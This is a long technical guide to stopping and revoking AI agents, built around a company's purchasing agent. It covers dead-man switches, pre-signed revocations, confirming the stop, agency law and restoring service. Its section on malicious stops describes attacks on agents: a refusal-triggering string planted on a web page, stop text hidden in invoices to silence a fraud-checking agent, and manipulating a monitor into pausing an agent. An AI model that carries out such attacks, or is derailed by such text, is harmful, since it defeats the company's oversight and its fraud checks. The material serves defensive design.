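What a lapse should block depends on the job. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, on an outage in October 2025, describes management software that holds a lease on each physical server and must renew it regularly. When a database fault prevented renewals, leases ran out across the fleet. Customers' existing virtual machines kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on servers without a lease. That rule suits a cloud company, whose customers want their machines to keep running,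 but it would not halt an agent that is already at work.

After AWS repaired the database, it took another three hours to restore all the servers, because so many needed new leases that the attempts timed out before they finished. A company that brings back a large fleet of agents should expect the same rush of lease requests.

### A dead-man switch that nobody had connected

*ERC-8370*, a standard proposed in 2026 for agents that hold money on Ethereum-type blockchains, attaches limits to an agent's identity, such as a spending cap, an expiry date and a list of permitted payees. Any agent that this agent creates inherits the limits and can tighten but not loosen them. The limits can include a dead-man switch, which requires the agent to get regular renewals from a guardian, a key holder outside the agent's own code.

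The author built a working version on a test network and later tried to break it. According to the author's follow-up post in the *ERC-8370* discussion, four AI models each received the program's source code and a claim to refute. The author ran every attack they suggested against the program or a local copy, so a mistaken suggestion could do no harm. Three of the four models found real problems.

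The review showed that the dead-man switch did nothing. The program stored the setting and passed it on to new agents, but never read it when deciding whether an agent could act. The program also had no renewal function.

Earlier tests confirmed that a new agent could not have a weaker lease than its parent, but they passed because they checked only the setting, not its effect. The purchasing company should therefore cut off heartbeats to a dummy agent and try to make a payment a minute later. If the payment goes through, the switch does not work.

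The author then hesitated to write the missing renewal function because every other rule in the design only tightens restrictions. Renewal would be the first function to loosen any, even if no agent could outlast its parent's expiry date. The author instead proposed fixing the length of a renewal period, the number of periods and the final end date when the agent is created. Each renewal would add exactly one period, and none could go past the end date. The guardian could approve or refuse the next period but not choose its length.

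Suppose the finance director allows the purchasing agent 52 periods of one week, starting on 12 January 2027. Somebody then has to approve each new week. Unlike an automatic heartbeat, this approval shows that a person is still responsible for the agent. A thief who stole the renewal key could keep the agent running until 11 January 2028 at the latest. The agent would stop unnecessarily if everyone forgot to renew, so the company should send reminders several days ahead.

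The author worries most about how these periods work across generations of agents. For example, a sub-agent might renew for a week on Thursday, while its parent's period ends on Friday and nobody renews it. The sub-agent would have six days left unless the provider also checked the parent. The provider should therefore accept a sub-agent's payments only while every agent above it also has a current period.

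### Combining heartbeats with a pre-signed revocation

Heartbeats and revocations fail in different ways, so the company can benefit from using both. The provider refuses a payment if it holds a valid revocation or if the heartbeat is too old, and whichever takes effect first ends the agent's authority. RevGuard, a hackathon prototype for agents on the Arbitrum blockchain, defines the stop window as the shortest of the credential's remaining lifetime, the heartbeat's lifetime and the time a revocation takes to register.

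The table applies the rule to the purchasing agent. It assumes that the engineer publishes the revocation and turns off the heartbeat service at the same time, that a pushed revocation takes 10 seconds, and that credentials last 24 hours, an example lifetime from Deochake.

| Situation | What stops the agents | Longest stop window | Maximum exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Revocation | 10 seconds | $200 |
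| An attacker blocks the revocation | Missing heartbeats | 40 seconds | $800 |
| A thief has the heartbeat key | Revocation | 10 seconds | $200 |
| A thief has the heartbeat key and blocks the revocation | Expiry of the credential | 24 hours | $1.7 million |

Deochake considers a long credential lifetime acceptable because the heartbeats normally end the agent's access first. The last row is a reason to choose a shorter lifetime. With one-hour credentials, the exposure falls to $72,000, provided the thief cannot also issue new credentials.

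The second row depends on somebody turning off the heartbeats, but an outside trigger holder may have the revocation and no access to the heartbeat service. The service should therefore stop sending heartbeats when it receives a valid revocation, and relayers should deliver the file to the service as well as to the provider. An attacker who wants to keep the agents running then has to block both deliveries.

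The provider can start accepting payments again when heartbeats return after a silence, but after a revocation it must keep refusing them, however fresh the heartbeat is.

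## Confirming that the agent has stopped and restoring service

Once the payment provider has the revocation, the company still has to find out whether anything can act on the authority it has withdrawn. A timeline of the queued payment that Zhu and Wang warn about shows why the usual signs of success are not enough:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The agent reserves $200, and the provider's queue accepts an instruction to capture it |
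| 12:00:05 | The company cancels the task and receives an acknowledgement |
| 12:00:10 | The company revokes the agent's token |
| 12:00:15 | The agent's process exits |
| 12:00:40 | A worker program takes the instruction from the queue and captures the $200 |

In Zhu and Wang's version, the worker program also serves a second principal, so the company can't simply shut it down.

### Accounting for everything the root started

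Zhu and Wang's method establishes whether a withdrawn root delegation can still cause a new action at any service on a fixed list. It has four steps:

1. The company retires the root. Its ledger records the retirement, freezes the list of services that could act under the root, and freezes a second list of work that one service has already handed to another. Nobody can issue new authority under the root after this.
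2. Each service installs a fence, a point in its own log after which it refuses any action that relies on the retired root. It issues a signed receipt for each action still outstanding at the retirement, or accepted between then and the fence.
3. The services account for work in transit. Every handoff has a unique number, which must match exactly one ending: the receiving service accepted the work, refused it or let it expire under an enforced deadline.
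4. Each service signs a report, and a verifier combines them. The reports must concern the same retirement, cover every service on the list and leave no handoff unexplained.

If a provider checks for revocations at capture, its fence is in place once it starts enforcing the revocation. If that takes 30 seconds, about three of the agent's payments go through first, and the provider has to list them. The method compares events only within one service's log, so different companies' clocks do not need to agree.

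The third step is necessary because every service can correctly report that it has no work left while work is still in transit between them. For example, a contractor's server might send an order and then report an empty outbox, while the payment provider reports an empty inbox just before the order arrives. Comparing the number of orders sent and received would not reliably catch this, because both totals could be 50 if one order arrived twice while another was still in transit.

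Zhu and Wang prove that the method never reports a stop while the retired root can still cause an action, if the list is complete and the services enforce their fences and report accurately. A forgotten courier account would make the list incomplete. A pre-signed revocation could trigger the retirement, but the other steps need live responses from every service.

### Why silence is not a confirmation

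The verifier returns one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Every service has a fence, and all earlier work has a known ending | The provider lists three payments before its fence and none after it |
| Not stopped | At least one piece of work can still take effect, or an action got past a fence | A scheduled order is still waiting at a service without a fence |
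| Cannot tell | Evidence is missing or contradictory | The courier's system does not answer |

If the courier does not answer and the verifier knows of a waiting order, the verdict is "not stopped", because one live order is enough for that verdict.

Waiting longer does not justify changing "cannot tell" to "stopped". The courier may be silent because it has nothing left to do, or because it has a delayed job and a broken connection, and a verifier could not reliably distinguish the two from outside. But if the courier itself enforces a deadline by refusing heartbeats older than 40 seconds, and its clock is reliable, the passage of time does end the agent's authority there.

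A company using ordinary services would probably get "cannot tell" for many of them, because the method depends on signed reports that a typical service has no reason to produce today. The company can still limit the damage, for example by asking its bank to block the card that such a service charges. It should keep the incident open until someone has checked the service's records.

### Late actions in tests

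Zhu and Wang's tests were small and artificial. They ran 17 cases with a ledger stored in a file, a separate worker process and actions that were only log entries, with no outside provider involved. All 17 came out as planned. The fence held after a restart, and it also stopped a process that had loaded its records before the retirement. A separate checking program rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide a violation. These results show that the program follows its design, but they don't show how payment providers or code hosts would behave.

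*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports the same kind of failure in real software. The tests included Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, and NATS and Kafka, which pass messages between programs. Santos-Grueiro let each system authorise a piece of work, paused the work, withdrew the permission or cleared the queue, waited for the system's usual success signal, and then released the work.

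| System | Sign of success | Late actions | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Permission removed | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| NATS | No stored or pending messages | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Kafka | Every server had applied the revocation | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The repairs checked permission again before saving, waited for work that had already left the queue, and delayed the success signal until earlier requests had finished. Legitimate work still completed in every trial. Santos-Grueiro paused the work deliberately, so the 100% failure rates do not measure how often these failures happen in normal use. But a payment provider may well run on software like this, and its "revocation applied" message could be premature for the same reason.

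### Sub-agents that also work for someone else

Suppose one of the purchasing agent's sub-agents books deliveries, and a neighbouring company that shares the warehouse has also authorised this delivery agent. The delivery agent uses an address checker run by a contractor. The purchasing company then withdraws the link between its purchasing agent and the delivery agent.

The simplest rule cancels everything below that link. It stops the delivery agent and the address checker, and the neighbour's deliveries stop too, although the neighbour withdrew nothing. *VERA*, by Liu, Yu and Jiang, instead cancels the single link and works out who has lost authority:

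agents with a valid chain to some principal before the change − agents with one afterward

Here neither agent loses all authority, because the neighbour's chain still reaches both. If the neighbour had never authorised the delivery agent, both would lose all authority.

If the delivery agent keeps running, it may finish the purchasing company's cancelled bookings on the neighbour's authority. Zhu and Wang therefore require a fresh authorisation for each piece of work that continues. Each authorisation must rest on a current grant that does not depend on the retired root, and must cover exactly the same operation. If the delivery agent has itself been hijacked, cancelling one link is not enough, and both companies should withdraw their authority.

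They also have to work out the combined effect of those two withdrawals. Taken separately, each withdrawal appears to leave the delivery agent with the other company's authority, so software that adds up the separate results would not stop any agent. Liu and colleagues simulated nearly 40,000 such batches of withdrawals on random networks of agents. In about 21% of the batches, adding up the separate results missed at least one agent that should have stopped.

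In the main test, the researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another source of authority, *VERA* kept the agent working, while cancelling the whole subtree stopped it. That result follows almost directly from the two rules. The more informative finding is that 13 of the 25 combinations had a shared agent at all, although the researchers chose the workflows. They also extracted 47 workflow graphs from public LangGraph applications, and 31 had a step with more than one parent. Those graphs show how work flows, which is only a rough guide to who authorised whom.

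The opposite error, missing an agent that should stop, is more dangerous. A company that cancels only the agents in its own records would miss the contractor's address checker. In the LangGraph tests, this approach missed agents in all 880 withdrawals that should have stopped an agent in another organisation. *VERA* does not deliver anything itself, so it avoids this error only if relying parties have the signed links and the revocation. It also treats one valid chain as enough, so it would need a different rule for an agent that requires approval from both companies.

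### Payments that race the revocation

If a payment and a revocation reach the provider within the same second, the check at capture determines which came first. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested a similar check on coding agents that fixed bugs and then published the result. In 12 runs, someone silently withdrew permission to publish to the live system while the agent was working. A service that checked only whether the code's destination had changed accepted all 12 updates, while one that also checked current permission accepted none.

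After 11 of 12 such refusals, the agents instead published to a test system for which they had separate permission. The instructions allowed this, so the agents did nothing wrong, but it would surprise a company that expects one revocation to end all activity.

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes what to do when a revocation arrives after a request has been sent. As under Schrock's rules, the revocation blocks only future requests, so the company has to find out what happened to the earlier one.

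Suppose the agent submits a $200 order at noon, the company revokes its authority three seconds later, and the provider's reply gets lost. A replacement agent that assumed the order had failed would place it again, and the company might pay twice. Under Tong and colleagues' rules, the $200 stays counted against the budget until the provider confirms either that the payment went through or that it did not and never can. The company may place one replacement order only in the second case. If the provider can't confirm either outcome, someone has to check the account by hand.

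Tong and colleagues tried this with Stripe, an online payment company, using its test mode, which moves no money. In 30 trials, they sent a confirmation and a cancellation for the same payment at overlapping times. Stripe accepted the cancellation and rejected the confirmation every time. But 30 trials are too few to rule out a failure rate of almost one in ten, and live payments may behave differently. In ten more trials, their program crashed after Stripe had cancelled the payment but before the program had recorded the cancellation. After restarting, the program did not issue a replacement until it had looked up the payment at Stripe.

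### What the company can undo

Revocation doesn't reverse completed actions. Software engineers usually handle this with compensation, a second action that offsets the first. *Sagas*, a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem, applied the idea to long database jobs, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies it to AI agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends sorting actions in advance by whether they can be compensated for, and requiring explicit permission for those that can't.

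| Unwanted action | Can the company compensate? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An order for ordinary printer paper | Yes | Return the paper for a refund |
| An order for chairs with the company's logo | Partly | Cancel the order and pay for work already done |
| An e-mail telling a supplier the highest price the company will pay | No | None, because the supplier has read it |

Few designs for long-running agents include a way to undo an agent's changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that only 27 of 435 works described any way to roll them back.

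The stopped agent can't do the cleanup because it no longer has authority to cancel orders or request refunds. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents, requires separate authorisation for any compensating action. The company could prepare a separate delegation that lets a member of staff cancel orders and accept refunds to the original account, but not buy anything. If the company sets this up beforehand, staff can cancel a hijacked agent's orders while suppliers are still packing them.

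### What revocation does in agency law

Agency law also separates future authority from acts already done. Under *Section 204 of The Indian Contract Act, 1872*, reproduced on lawx.in, a principal cannot revoke authority for obligations that arise from what the agent has already done. If an agent has bought 1,000 bales of cotton in his own name as instructed, the principal cannot revoke the agent's authority to pay for them out of the principal's money.

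Revocation may not protect the principal against people who have not heard of it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US law, provides that revocation ends an agent's actual authority when the agent has notice of it. The agent may still have apparent authority, which lasts until the other party can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorised. The international rule quoted in UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues* is similar, and also lets a dismissed agent keep doing what is necessary to prevent harm to the principal.

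These rules were developed for people and companies, and a court might treat a software agent as the company's tool instead. Even so, the company should send the revocation to its suppliers as well as the payment provider, and keep proof of when each received it. A supplier who knew about the revocation would find it harder to argue that a later order looked genuine.

### Restoring service

Because the revocation is permanent, the company needs a new root even if the stop was a mistake. It should restore service in this order:

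1. Find out who published the revocation and why. Until the answer is clear, treat the stop as genuine.
2. Settle every order whose outcome is unknown, and remove old instructions from queues and schedulers.
3. Repair the cause of the stop.
4. Create new keys for the purchasing agent and its sub-agents.
5. Have the finance director sign a new root and its revocation together. An engineer tests the revocation, and the holders receive their shares.
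6. Issue new delegations under the new root, restart the heartbeats and let the agents work with a low spending limit for a day.

The third and fourth steps differ most between a true and a false stop.

| | After a true stop | After a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| Cause to repair | The fault or break-in that affected the agent | The leak or mistake that released the revocation |
| The agent's software and memory | Rebuild from a copy made before the trouble | Keep, if the logs show nothing unusual |
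| Passwords and keys the agent could read | Replace all of them | Replace any that the same leak may have exposed |
| Storage for the revocation shares | Keep, unless the attacker reached it | Replace before issuing new shares |

The last row matters because the thief could stop the agent again on the day it returns to service if the new shares go into the same compromised password manager.

After a false stop, the company loses business every hour, so it has good reason to restart the agents quickly. It can save time by preparing the new root and delegations in advance and leaving them unsigned, but it should still test the new revocation before restarting the agents.

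Restoring the service does not necessarily make the kill switch usable again. Optimism explains that when a pause on one of its blockchains expires, withdrawals resume, but that chain cannot be paused again until the guardian, the account in charge of pauses, resets the control or extends the expired pause. An operator who noticed only that withdrawals were working again could discover during the next attack that the pause did not work. The purchasing company should therefore finish by checking that the new revocation matches the new root and that the holders can still be reached.

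### A drill with three measurements

Optimism's *Superchain withdrawal pause test* (2025) is a useful model for practising these steps. Optimism completed a drill on a test network on 14 April 2025 and scheduled another on the live network for 14 May. In the plan, the guardian pauses withdrawals, the security team confirms that the pause and the new response procedures work, and the guardian then lifts the pause. The notice gives no timings. A company that wants to know how a stop would affect its operations should record the time from the decision to the last accepted action, the number of services that the stop missed, and the time needed to restore service.

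Optimism's pause also shows why the second measurement matters. It blocks withdrawals through Optimism's own contracts, but cryptocurrency exchanges and independent bridges stay open. Optimism advises their operators to watch for a pause and stop moving assets when one occurs. A test of the contracts alone could pass while money was still leaving through the exchanges and bridges.

The purchasing company can run its drill with the dummy agent. It gives the agent a few dollars, lets it make a one-cent payment every 10 seconds, and has it queue some orders and schedule others for later. A colleague chooses when to call for the stop, without warning the holders, and writes down the time. The dummy agent must keep trying to act after the stop for at least as long as its longest scheduled job. If it stopped trying, the company wouldn't learn whether the services would have refused it.

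The results might look like this:

| Measurement | Result | Meaning for the real agents |
|---|---|---|
| Last accepted payment, main provider | 7 minutes 20 seconds | Up to $8,800 |
| Last accepted order, second provider | 41 minutes, from a scheduled job | The value of all orders scheduled there |
| Services missed | 1 of 4, a supplier's website that never stored the director's key | No limit until someone closes the account |
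| Time to restore | 3 hours 10 minutes | The length of a false stop |

In this example, the two holders took 6 minutes 30 seconds to reach each other and publish the file, and the main provider took the other 50 seconds. The holders' delay therefore accounts for $7,800 of the $8,800, so the company would gain more from a better way to contact them than from a faster provider. The second provider needs to check scheduled orders again before it accepts them.

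Each drill uses up the dummy agent's root and revocation, so the company also practises creating new ones. Twelve monthly drills without a failure would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 22%. If every drill took place on a quiet weekday morning, failures that happen only in other conditions might not show up. The company should therefore hold some drills at night, and at least one with its own e-mail and chat switched off.

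## Limiting malicious and accidental stops

Anything that makes the purchasing agent easier to stop also helps people with a bad reason to stop it. A competitor might want it offline during a sale, and a thief might want a ransom. The table orders the attacks by what the attacker needs. It is based on the earlier assumption that a false stop costs the company $20,000, and a new assumption that the company has 40 similar agents.

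| What the attacker needs | What the attacker does | Cost to the attacker | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Floods the payment provider with invalid revocations | A few rented servers | Little, unless the flood delays a genuine stop |
| Nothing | Plants text that makes the agent's model stop working | Minutes | Hours of lost work |
| A leaked revocation | Publishes it, or demands money not to | One message | $20,000, once per root |
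| Corrupt or frightened trigger holders | Gets them to publish | A bribe, and the risk that a holder reports it | $20,000 and a search for new holders |
| Control of the administrative system | Shuts down or erases everything | A break-in lasting hours or months | $800,000, and more if data is lost |

### Attacks that need no access

Suppose an attacker sends the payment provider 50,000 fake revocations a second to delay a genuine one. If one processor core can check 5,000 signatures a second, checking them all takes ten cores. Looking up the delegation's identifier before checking the signature might take a millionth of a second, so a single core could reject fakes with random identifiers using 5% of its time.

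An attacker who has seen the agent's delegation can defeat that shortcut. The agent shows the delegation to every relying party, so a supplier's employee could copy the real identifier and digest into the fakes and force the provider to check each signature. A large provider can dedicate ten cores to these checks, and its limit on each sender helps the engineer's file get through.

The flood would create more work for verifiers under the ATP protocol. ATP Core Contributors put the signature check ninth in a ten-step procedure, after the verifier has traced the identity back to its first version and collected every key the identity has had. A verifier that already stored those keys would avoid most of this work.

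Planting text is easier and has already stopped a working agent. Anthropic publishes a test string that made its Claude models refuse to continue, so that developers could check how their software handled refusals. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a post published under the name of an AI agent called tom, describes how somebody put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page. Every time the agent's scheduled program fetched the page, the session ended without an error message. Finding the cause took 12 hours.

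Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that if an application saved the conversation and replayed it after the visit, the string would cause another refusal each time until somebody removed it. Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026.

Other text can have the same effect. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) tested four kinds of text that a website could display to halt malicious agents. They also gave the text to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that were doing 250 harmless tasks.

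| Text on the page | Malicious runs halted at once | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| A direct command to stop | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| A legal warning | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Text optimised to make the agent judge its task illegitimate | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| A string of characters optimised to cause refusals | 6.1% | 48.4% |

Lee and colleagues call the near-total collapse in the second and third rows a denial of service. The direct command did more damage to harmless agents than to malicious ones, though the researchers ran each test only once and newer models may behave differently. They suggest that websites could limit the harm by placing such text only where misuse would be most serious, such as payment pages. But purchasing agents have to use those pages, so they would still encounter the text.

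A signature check at the payment provider does not stop these attacks, because they act on the model. The company has to filter what the agent reads and raise an alarm when a session ends unexpectedly.

Attackers sometimes want to stop an agent because it could catch them. Suppose the company uses a second agent to check invoices for fraud, and a dishonest supplier hides a stop string in an invoice. Olejnik points out in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that the check then ends before examining anything, and the record can look like a normal completion. The company should treat the invoice as unchecked and withhold payment until it has been checked by another method.

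### A leaked revocation and the threat to release it

A thief with a complete copy of the revocation can publish it at once or demand $15,000 to keep it secret. Paying would be a mistake because the thief can keep a copy and ask again. The company should instead move its agents to a new root, after which the stolen revocation can't stop them.

The planned replacement described earlier took more than two weeks, mostly for testing, but a company with the documents ready could do it in hours. If the thief published the file in the meantime, the company would suffer the false stop it was trying to avoid, but its new root would be partly ready.

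The threat is much worse if the company cannot move. ATP's draft on revocation argues that key theft is always detectable because "the attacker must either do nothing or destroy the identity". A thief could also threaten to destroy the identity, and replacing the keys would not remove the threat, because ATP lets retired keys revoke the identity. The thief can give "key-compromised" as the reason for revoking it, which casts doubt on the identity's past records. Nobody appears to have reported such a case yet.

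### When somebody entrusted with the power uses it

The best-documented mass revocation forced by a business partner happened in 2018. Trustico resold website certificates that DigiCert, a large issuer, had taken over from Symantec. Rowley (2018), in *How do you handle mass revocation requests?*, gives DigiCert's account:

1. On 2 February, Trustico asked DigiCert to revoke every certificate that customers had ordered through it, about 50,000 in all.
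2. DigiCert wanted either the website owners' consent or proof that somebody had compromised the keys.
3. On 27 February, after Rowley asked for proof, Trustico sent a file containing about 23,000 customers' private keys.
4. Industry rules gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke a certificate whose key had been exposed. It announced on 28 February that it would revoke those certificates that day and leave the rest alone.

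DigiCert (2018) said in a public statement that Trustico's chief executive had e-mailed the keys and that this "gave us no choice". Trustico's Zane Lucas disputed this in a reply to Rowley, saying that no keys had been compromised and that Trustico wanted to move customers away from certificates it no longer trusted. Trustico had built a system to issue replacements automatically, but it failed on the day.

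Trustico had the keys because customers could generate them on its website. According to a statement quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *E-Mailing Private HTTPS Keys* (2018), it kept them in cold storage "for the purpose of revocation". This was dangerous because anyone who stole the keys could also have impersonated the customers' websites. Pre-signed revocations would have let Trustico cancel the certificates without that risk, but it could still have cancelled thousands at once against customers' wishes.

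Lucas also said that DigiCert had ended its contract with Trustico on 25 February, two days before Trustico sent the keys. Whatever Trustico's motive, a trigger holder's interests can change when a business relationship ends. If the purchasing company stops using its monitoring firm, it should replace the root before the contract expires.

Bribery is easiest when one person can stop the agent alone. A competitor who would gain $50,000 if the purchasing agent stopped for a day could offer that person $10,000 and still profit. When two of the five holders have to agree, the competitor must approach at least two people, any of whom might report the offer. Requiring two also protects a threatened holder, who can hand over a share without stopping the agent.

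A rival's agent might be able to trigger a stop without corrupting anybody. If the company lets a monitoring program pause the purchasing agent when its orders look abnormal, a supplier's agent could send hundreds of misleading discount offers so that the purchasing agent places unusual orders and the monitor pauses it. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrates a related attack, in which carefully chosen text makes a safety filter block legitimate requests.

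An automatic monitor should therefore have less power than a human holder. It could pause payments to the supplier involved or lower the agent's spending limit from $200 to $20, but only a person could stop the agent completely. No supplier's agent should hold the trigger, because it could stop a customer's agent that was about to buy from someone else.

### Control of the administrative system

On 11 March 2026, attackers used a device-management system to shut down much of Stryker, a US maker of medical equipment. Microsoft's Intune, which companies use to manage employees' laptops and phones, can erase a lost device. A source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the attackers appeared to have sent Intune's erase command to every connected device. An employee said the command had also wiped personal phones with Microsoft Outlook on them.

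*Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* (McCann, 2026) reports that the group claiming responsibility said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems and forced offices in 79 countries to close. Stryker's chief executive put the number at 40,000 laptops. MedTech Dive reports that ordering, shipping and manufacturing stopped for weeks and that quarterly sales fell about $317 million short of analysts' forecasts. Stryker expected to recover the business later in the year. The attack also affected some orders from Britain's National Health Service, which needed a temporary ordering system, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

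A smaller attack in South Korea shows that a stolen off switch can also help hide another attack. Genians' *State-Sponsored Remote Wipe Tactics Targeting Android Devices* (2025) describes attackers linked to North Korea who had stolen victims' Google passwords. In September 2025 they used Google's service for finding lost phones to check that a victim was away from home, then erased the victim's phone and tablet. They repeated the command more than three times to delay recovery. Meanwhile, they used the victim's messaging account on a computer to send malware to the victim's friends. The wipe kept the victim from seeing messages that might have revealed the attack. The attackers had also deleted Google's security alerts from the victim's e-mail.

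Attackers now also use AI agents for such break-ins. Weizman and Mudi (2026), in *Storm-3168*, describe agent-driven attacks that used stolen program accounts to delete resources in Microsoft's cloud. Tom's Hardware, in *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, reports that another group gained privileged access in under three hours in some of its attacks. Gaining administrative control still takes more work than using a leaked file, but a company can't count on it taking weeks.

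Two lessons apply to agents. A stop should not destroy anything, because most of the damage at Stryker came from erasing devices rather than disconnecting them. If someone steals a revoke-only key that cannot delete an agent's memory, logs or settings, they can only interrupt the agent. Alerts about a stop should also go to accounts that the stop's operator cannot control, and staff should check what else happened while the agent was down.

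The comparison is limited because an Intune administrator could reach every device, whereas a pre-signed revocation affects only one root. The company loses that advantage if it keeps all 40 revocations in the administrative system or lets the same administrator deactivate every agent from a console.

### When halting does harm

The false stops described so far waste time and money, but a stop can also leave something in a dangerous condition, even when the principal wanted the stop.

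Suppose a revocation arrives after a finance agent has taken $50,000 from one bank but before it has delivered the money to another. The second bank refuses the instruction, and the money sits in an intermediary's account. Khan found that some frameworks repeat an interrupted step, so restarting the agent could send the money twice. Contracts should therefore specify what happens to unfinished work. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that the revocation document settle the legal position of acts before and after the stop, whichever technical control halted the agent. Schrock's format has no room for such terms, so the company would have to put them in the delegation or a separate agreement.

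An agent that runs a physical process needs a fallback that takes over when the agent is stopped. If an agent controls the temperature of an industrial oven, revoking its authority may leave the heater at its last setting. The oven needs a simple local controller that switches it off when the agent's commands stop, while a freezer full of vaccines needs one that keeps it running. The fallback must be set up in advance because a modern stop can be too quick for an orderly handover. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites NVIDIA's statement that its Sentry hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds.

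One root may also support many customers. If a software vendor runs purchasing agents for 5,000 companies under a single root, one leaked revocation costs those companies $20,000 each, or $100 million in total. The vendor should give each customer a separate root.

For the purchasing agent, a safe state means that nothing it started can spend more money, every unfinished order has a person responsible for it, and staff can still buy urgent supplies.

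| At the moment of the stop | What happens in the safe state |
|---|---|
| New orders and payments | Relying parties refuse them |
| Money reserved but not captured | The payment provider releases it |
| Payment captured, order unconfirmed | A named member of staff contacts the supplier |
| Deposit paid, balance due today | Staff decide whether to pay the balance themselves |
| Logs and the agent's memory | The company keeps them and blocks changes |
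| Urgent supplies | Staff buy them with a company card that has a low limit |

After a stop, the provider should release money it has reserved but not yet captured. Otherwise, a hijacked agent that expected a stop could reserve 100 payments in advance and collect $20,000 afterward. Releasing the money may inconvenience suppliers and delay some legitimate deliveries, but staff can fix the delays by ordering again.

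The fraud-checking agent needs a different safe state. If it stops, payments it has not checked should stop too, because otherwise stopping the agent would let them through.

### What each defence costs in a real emergency

A defence against false stops can also delay a genuine one. The table shows the extra exposure for the purchasing agent and its sub-agents, which can spend $20 a second.

| Defence | Delay to a genuine stop | Extra exposure |
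|---|---|---|
| Cheap checks before signature checks | Almost none | Almost none |
| Ten-minute wait before payments stop | 10 minutes | $12,000 |
| Immediate pause, with permanent revocation later | None | None while the pause holds |
| Pause that lapses after an hour unless confirmed | None at first | $72,000 an hour if nobody confirms |
| One message per agent, sent by hand to 40 agents | Up to 10 minutes | Up to $12,000 for the last agent |
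| One pause per holder until reappointment | None for the first pause | Depends on whether another holder can act |
| Copies marked for each group of holders | None | None |
| Limit of ten valid stops a minute across all customers | Up to 200 minutes if 2,000 customers stop together | Up to $240,000 for each customer |

#### Pausing first

Genians recommends that a phone receiving an erase command lock itself, wait briefly, alert the owner and confirm the owner's identity before erasing anything. The same order suits agents. The provider should block payments immediately and delay only the irreversible step.

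The provider could let any one of the five holders pause the agent for an hour and require a second holder to make the stop permanent. It would have to support a separate pause message, because Schrock's revocations are permanent. Letting the first holder act alone would avoid the holders' delay in the example drill and save up to $7,800 in an emergency, or about $780 a year if there is one emergency every ten years.

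A single leaked pause could then halt the agent for an hour. If a full false stop lasts 3 hours 10 minutes and costs $20,000, an hour costs about $6,300. With a 9.6% yearly chance that at least one of the five will leak, the expected cost is about $600 a year. By these figures, the pause is a slight improvement, and a much larger one for an agent that spends money faster.

An attacker who has hijacked the agent might cut off the other holders and wait for the hour-long pause to lapse. It would be safer to let the agent resume with a limit of $20 per payment, which reduces the exposure from $72,000 an hour to $7,200. If the agent could do irreversible damage in an hour, the pause should continue until two people agree to lift it, so that an attacker with only the director's key can't cancel a real stop.

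#### Requiring a second person

After the Stryker attack, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, advised companies to limit what each administrator can do and which devices they can reach. It also recommended using phishing-resistant login methods and requiring a second administrator's approval before a sensitive action such as a wipe.

Requiring a second approval is a good rule for erasing 40,000 laptops, but Intune's current version would work poorly for stopping an agent. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* explains that Intune doesn't notify approvers of a request. The requester has to contact them, then return after approval and select "Complete". Requests expire after three days without further action. If this process takes 25 minutes, the purchasing agent and its sub-agents can spend another $30,000. When an administrator complained in March about having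 to contact approvers by hand, Microsoft (2026) replied that it was investigating notifications.

Intune also blocks a second request for an object while one is pending. If an agent console had a similar rule, a hostile administrator could perhaps delay a stop by filing a request and leaving it unfinished, because others would have to reject it before filing their own. The company should keep two-person approval for erasing data, permanently revoking a root or stopping the whole fleet, and let one person pause a single agent.

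#### Separate messages and repeated triggers

If each agent has its own revocation file, a thief who steals one file can't halt all 40 agents. But in an emergency that affects all of them, somebody has to send 40 messages. Sending them by hand at 15 seconds each takes ten minutes, during which the fleet can spend up to $246,000. Software that publishes all the available files together removes almost all of that delay, though the files still need to be stored separately until then.

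The Korean attackers' repeated wipes are a reason to consider limiting how often one person can stop the same agent. After a holder uses a pause, the provider could refuse another from that holder until the company reappoints them. The first pause would be as fast as before. But after a false pause, that holder could not stop the agent if the company needed it stopped the next day, so the other holders' pauses must keep working.

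#### Identifying who triggered the stop

Microsoft's audit logs record who requested and approved each protected change. A pre-signed revocation leaves no such record, because it always carries the finance director's signature and anyone may deliver it.

The company can make a published revocation traceable by giving each pair of holders a different version. Five holders form ten pairs, so the director could sign ten revocations with effective times one minute apart, from 09:00 to 09:09 on 12 January, and split each one between the two members of a pair. Each holder would keep four halves, and any two holders could still stop the agent. If somebody published the 09:06 version, the company would know which pair's halves had produced it.

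That knowledge deters a corrupt holder without slowing an honest one. It identifies the copies but not who used them, because a burglar may have stolen them. The company would also have ten files to test and replace instead of one.

#### Why the provider should not limit valid stops

A flaw in a popular agent framework would cause a sudden rush of revocations, which a provider might mistake for an attack and slow down. If 2,000 customers revoked their agents at the same time and the provider accepted ten revocations a minute, the last customer would wait 200 minutes. The average wait would be 100 minutes, and customers like the purchasing company could lose $240 million in total.

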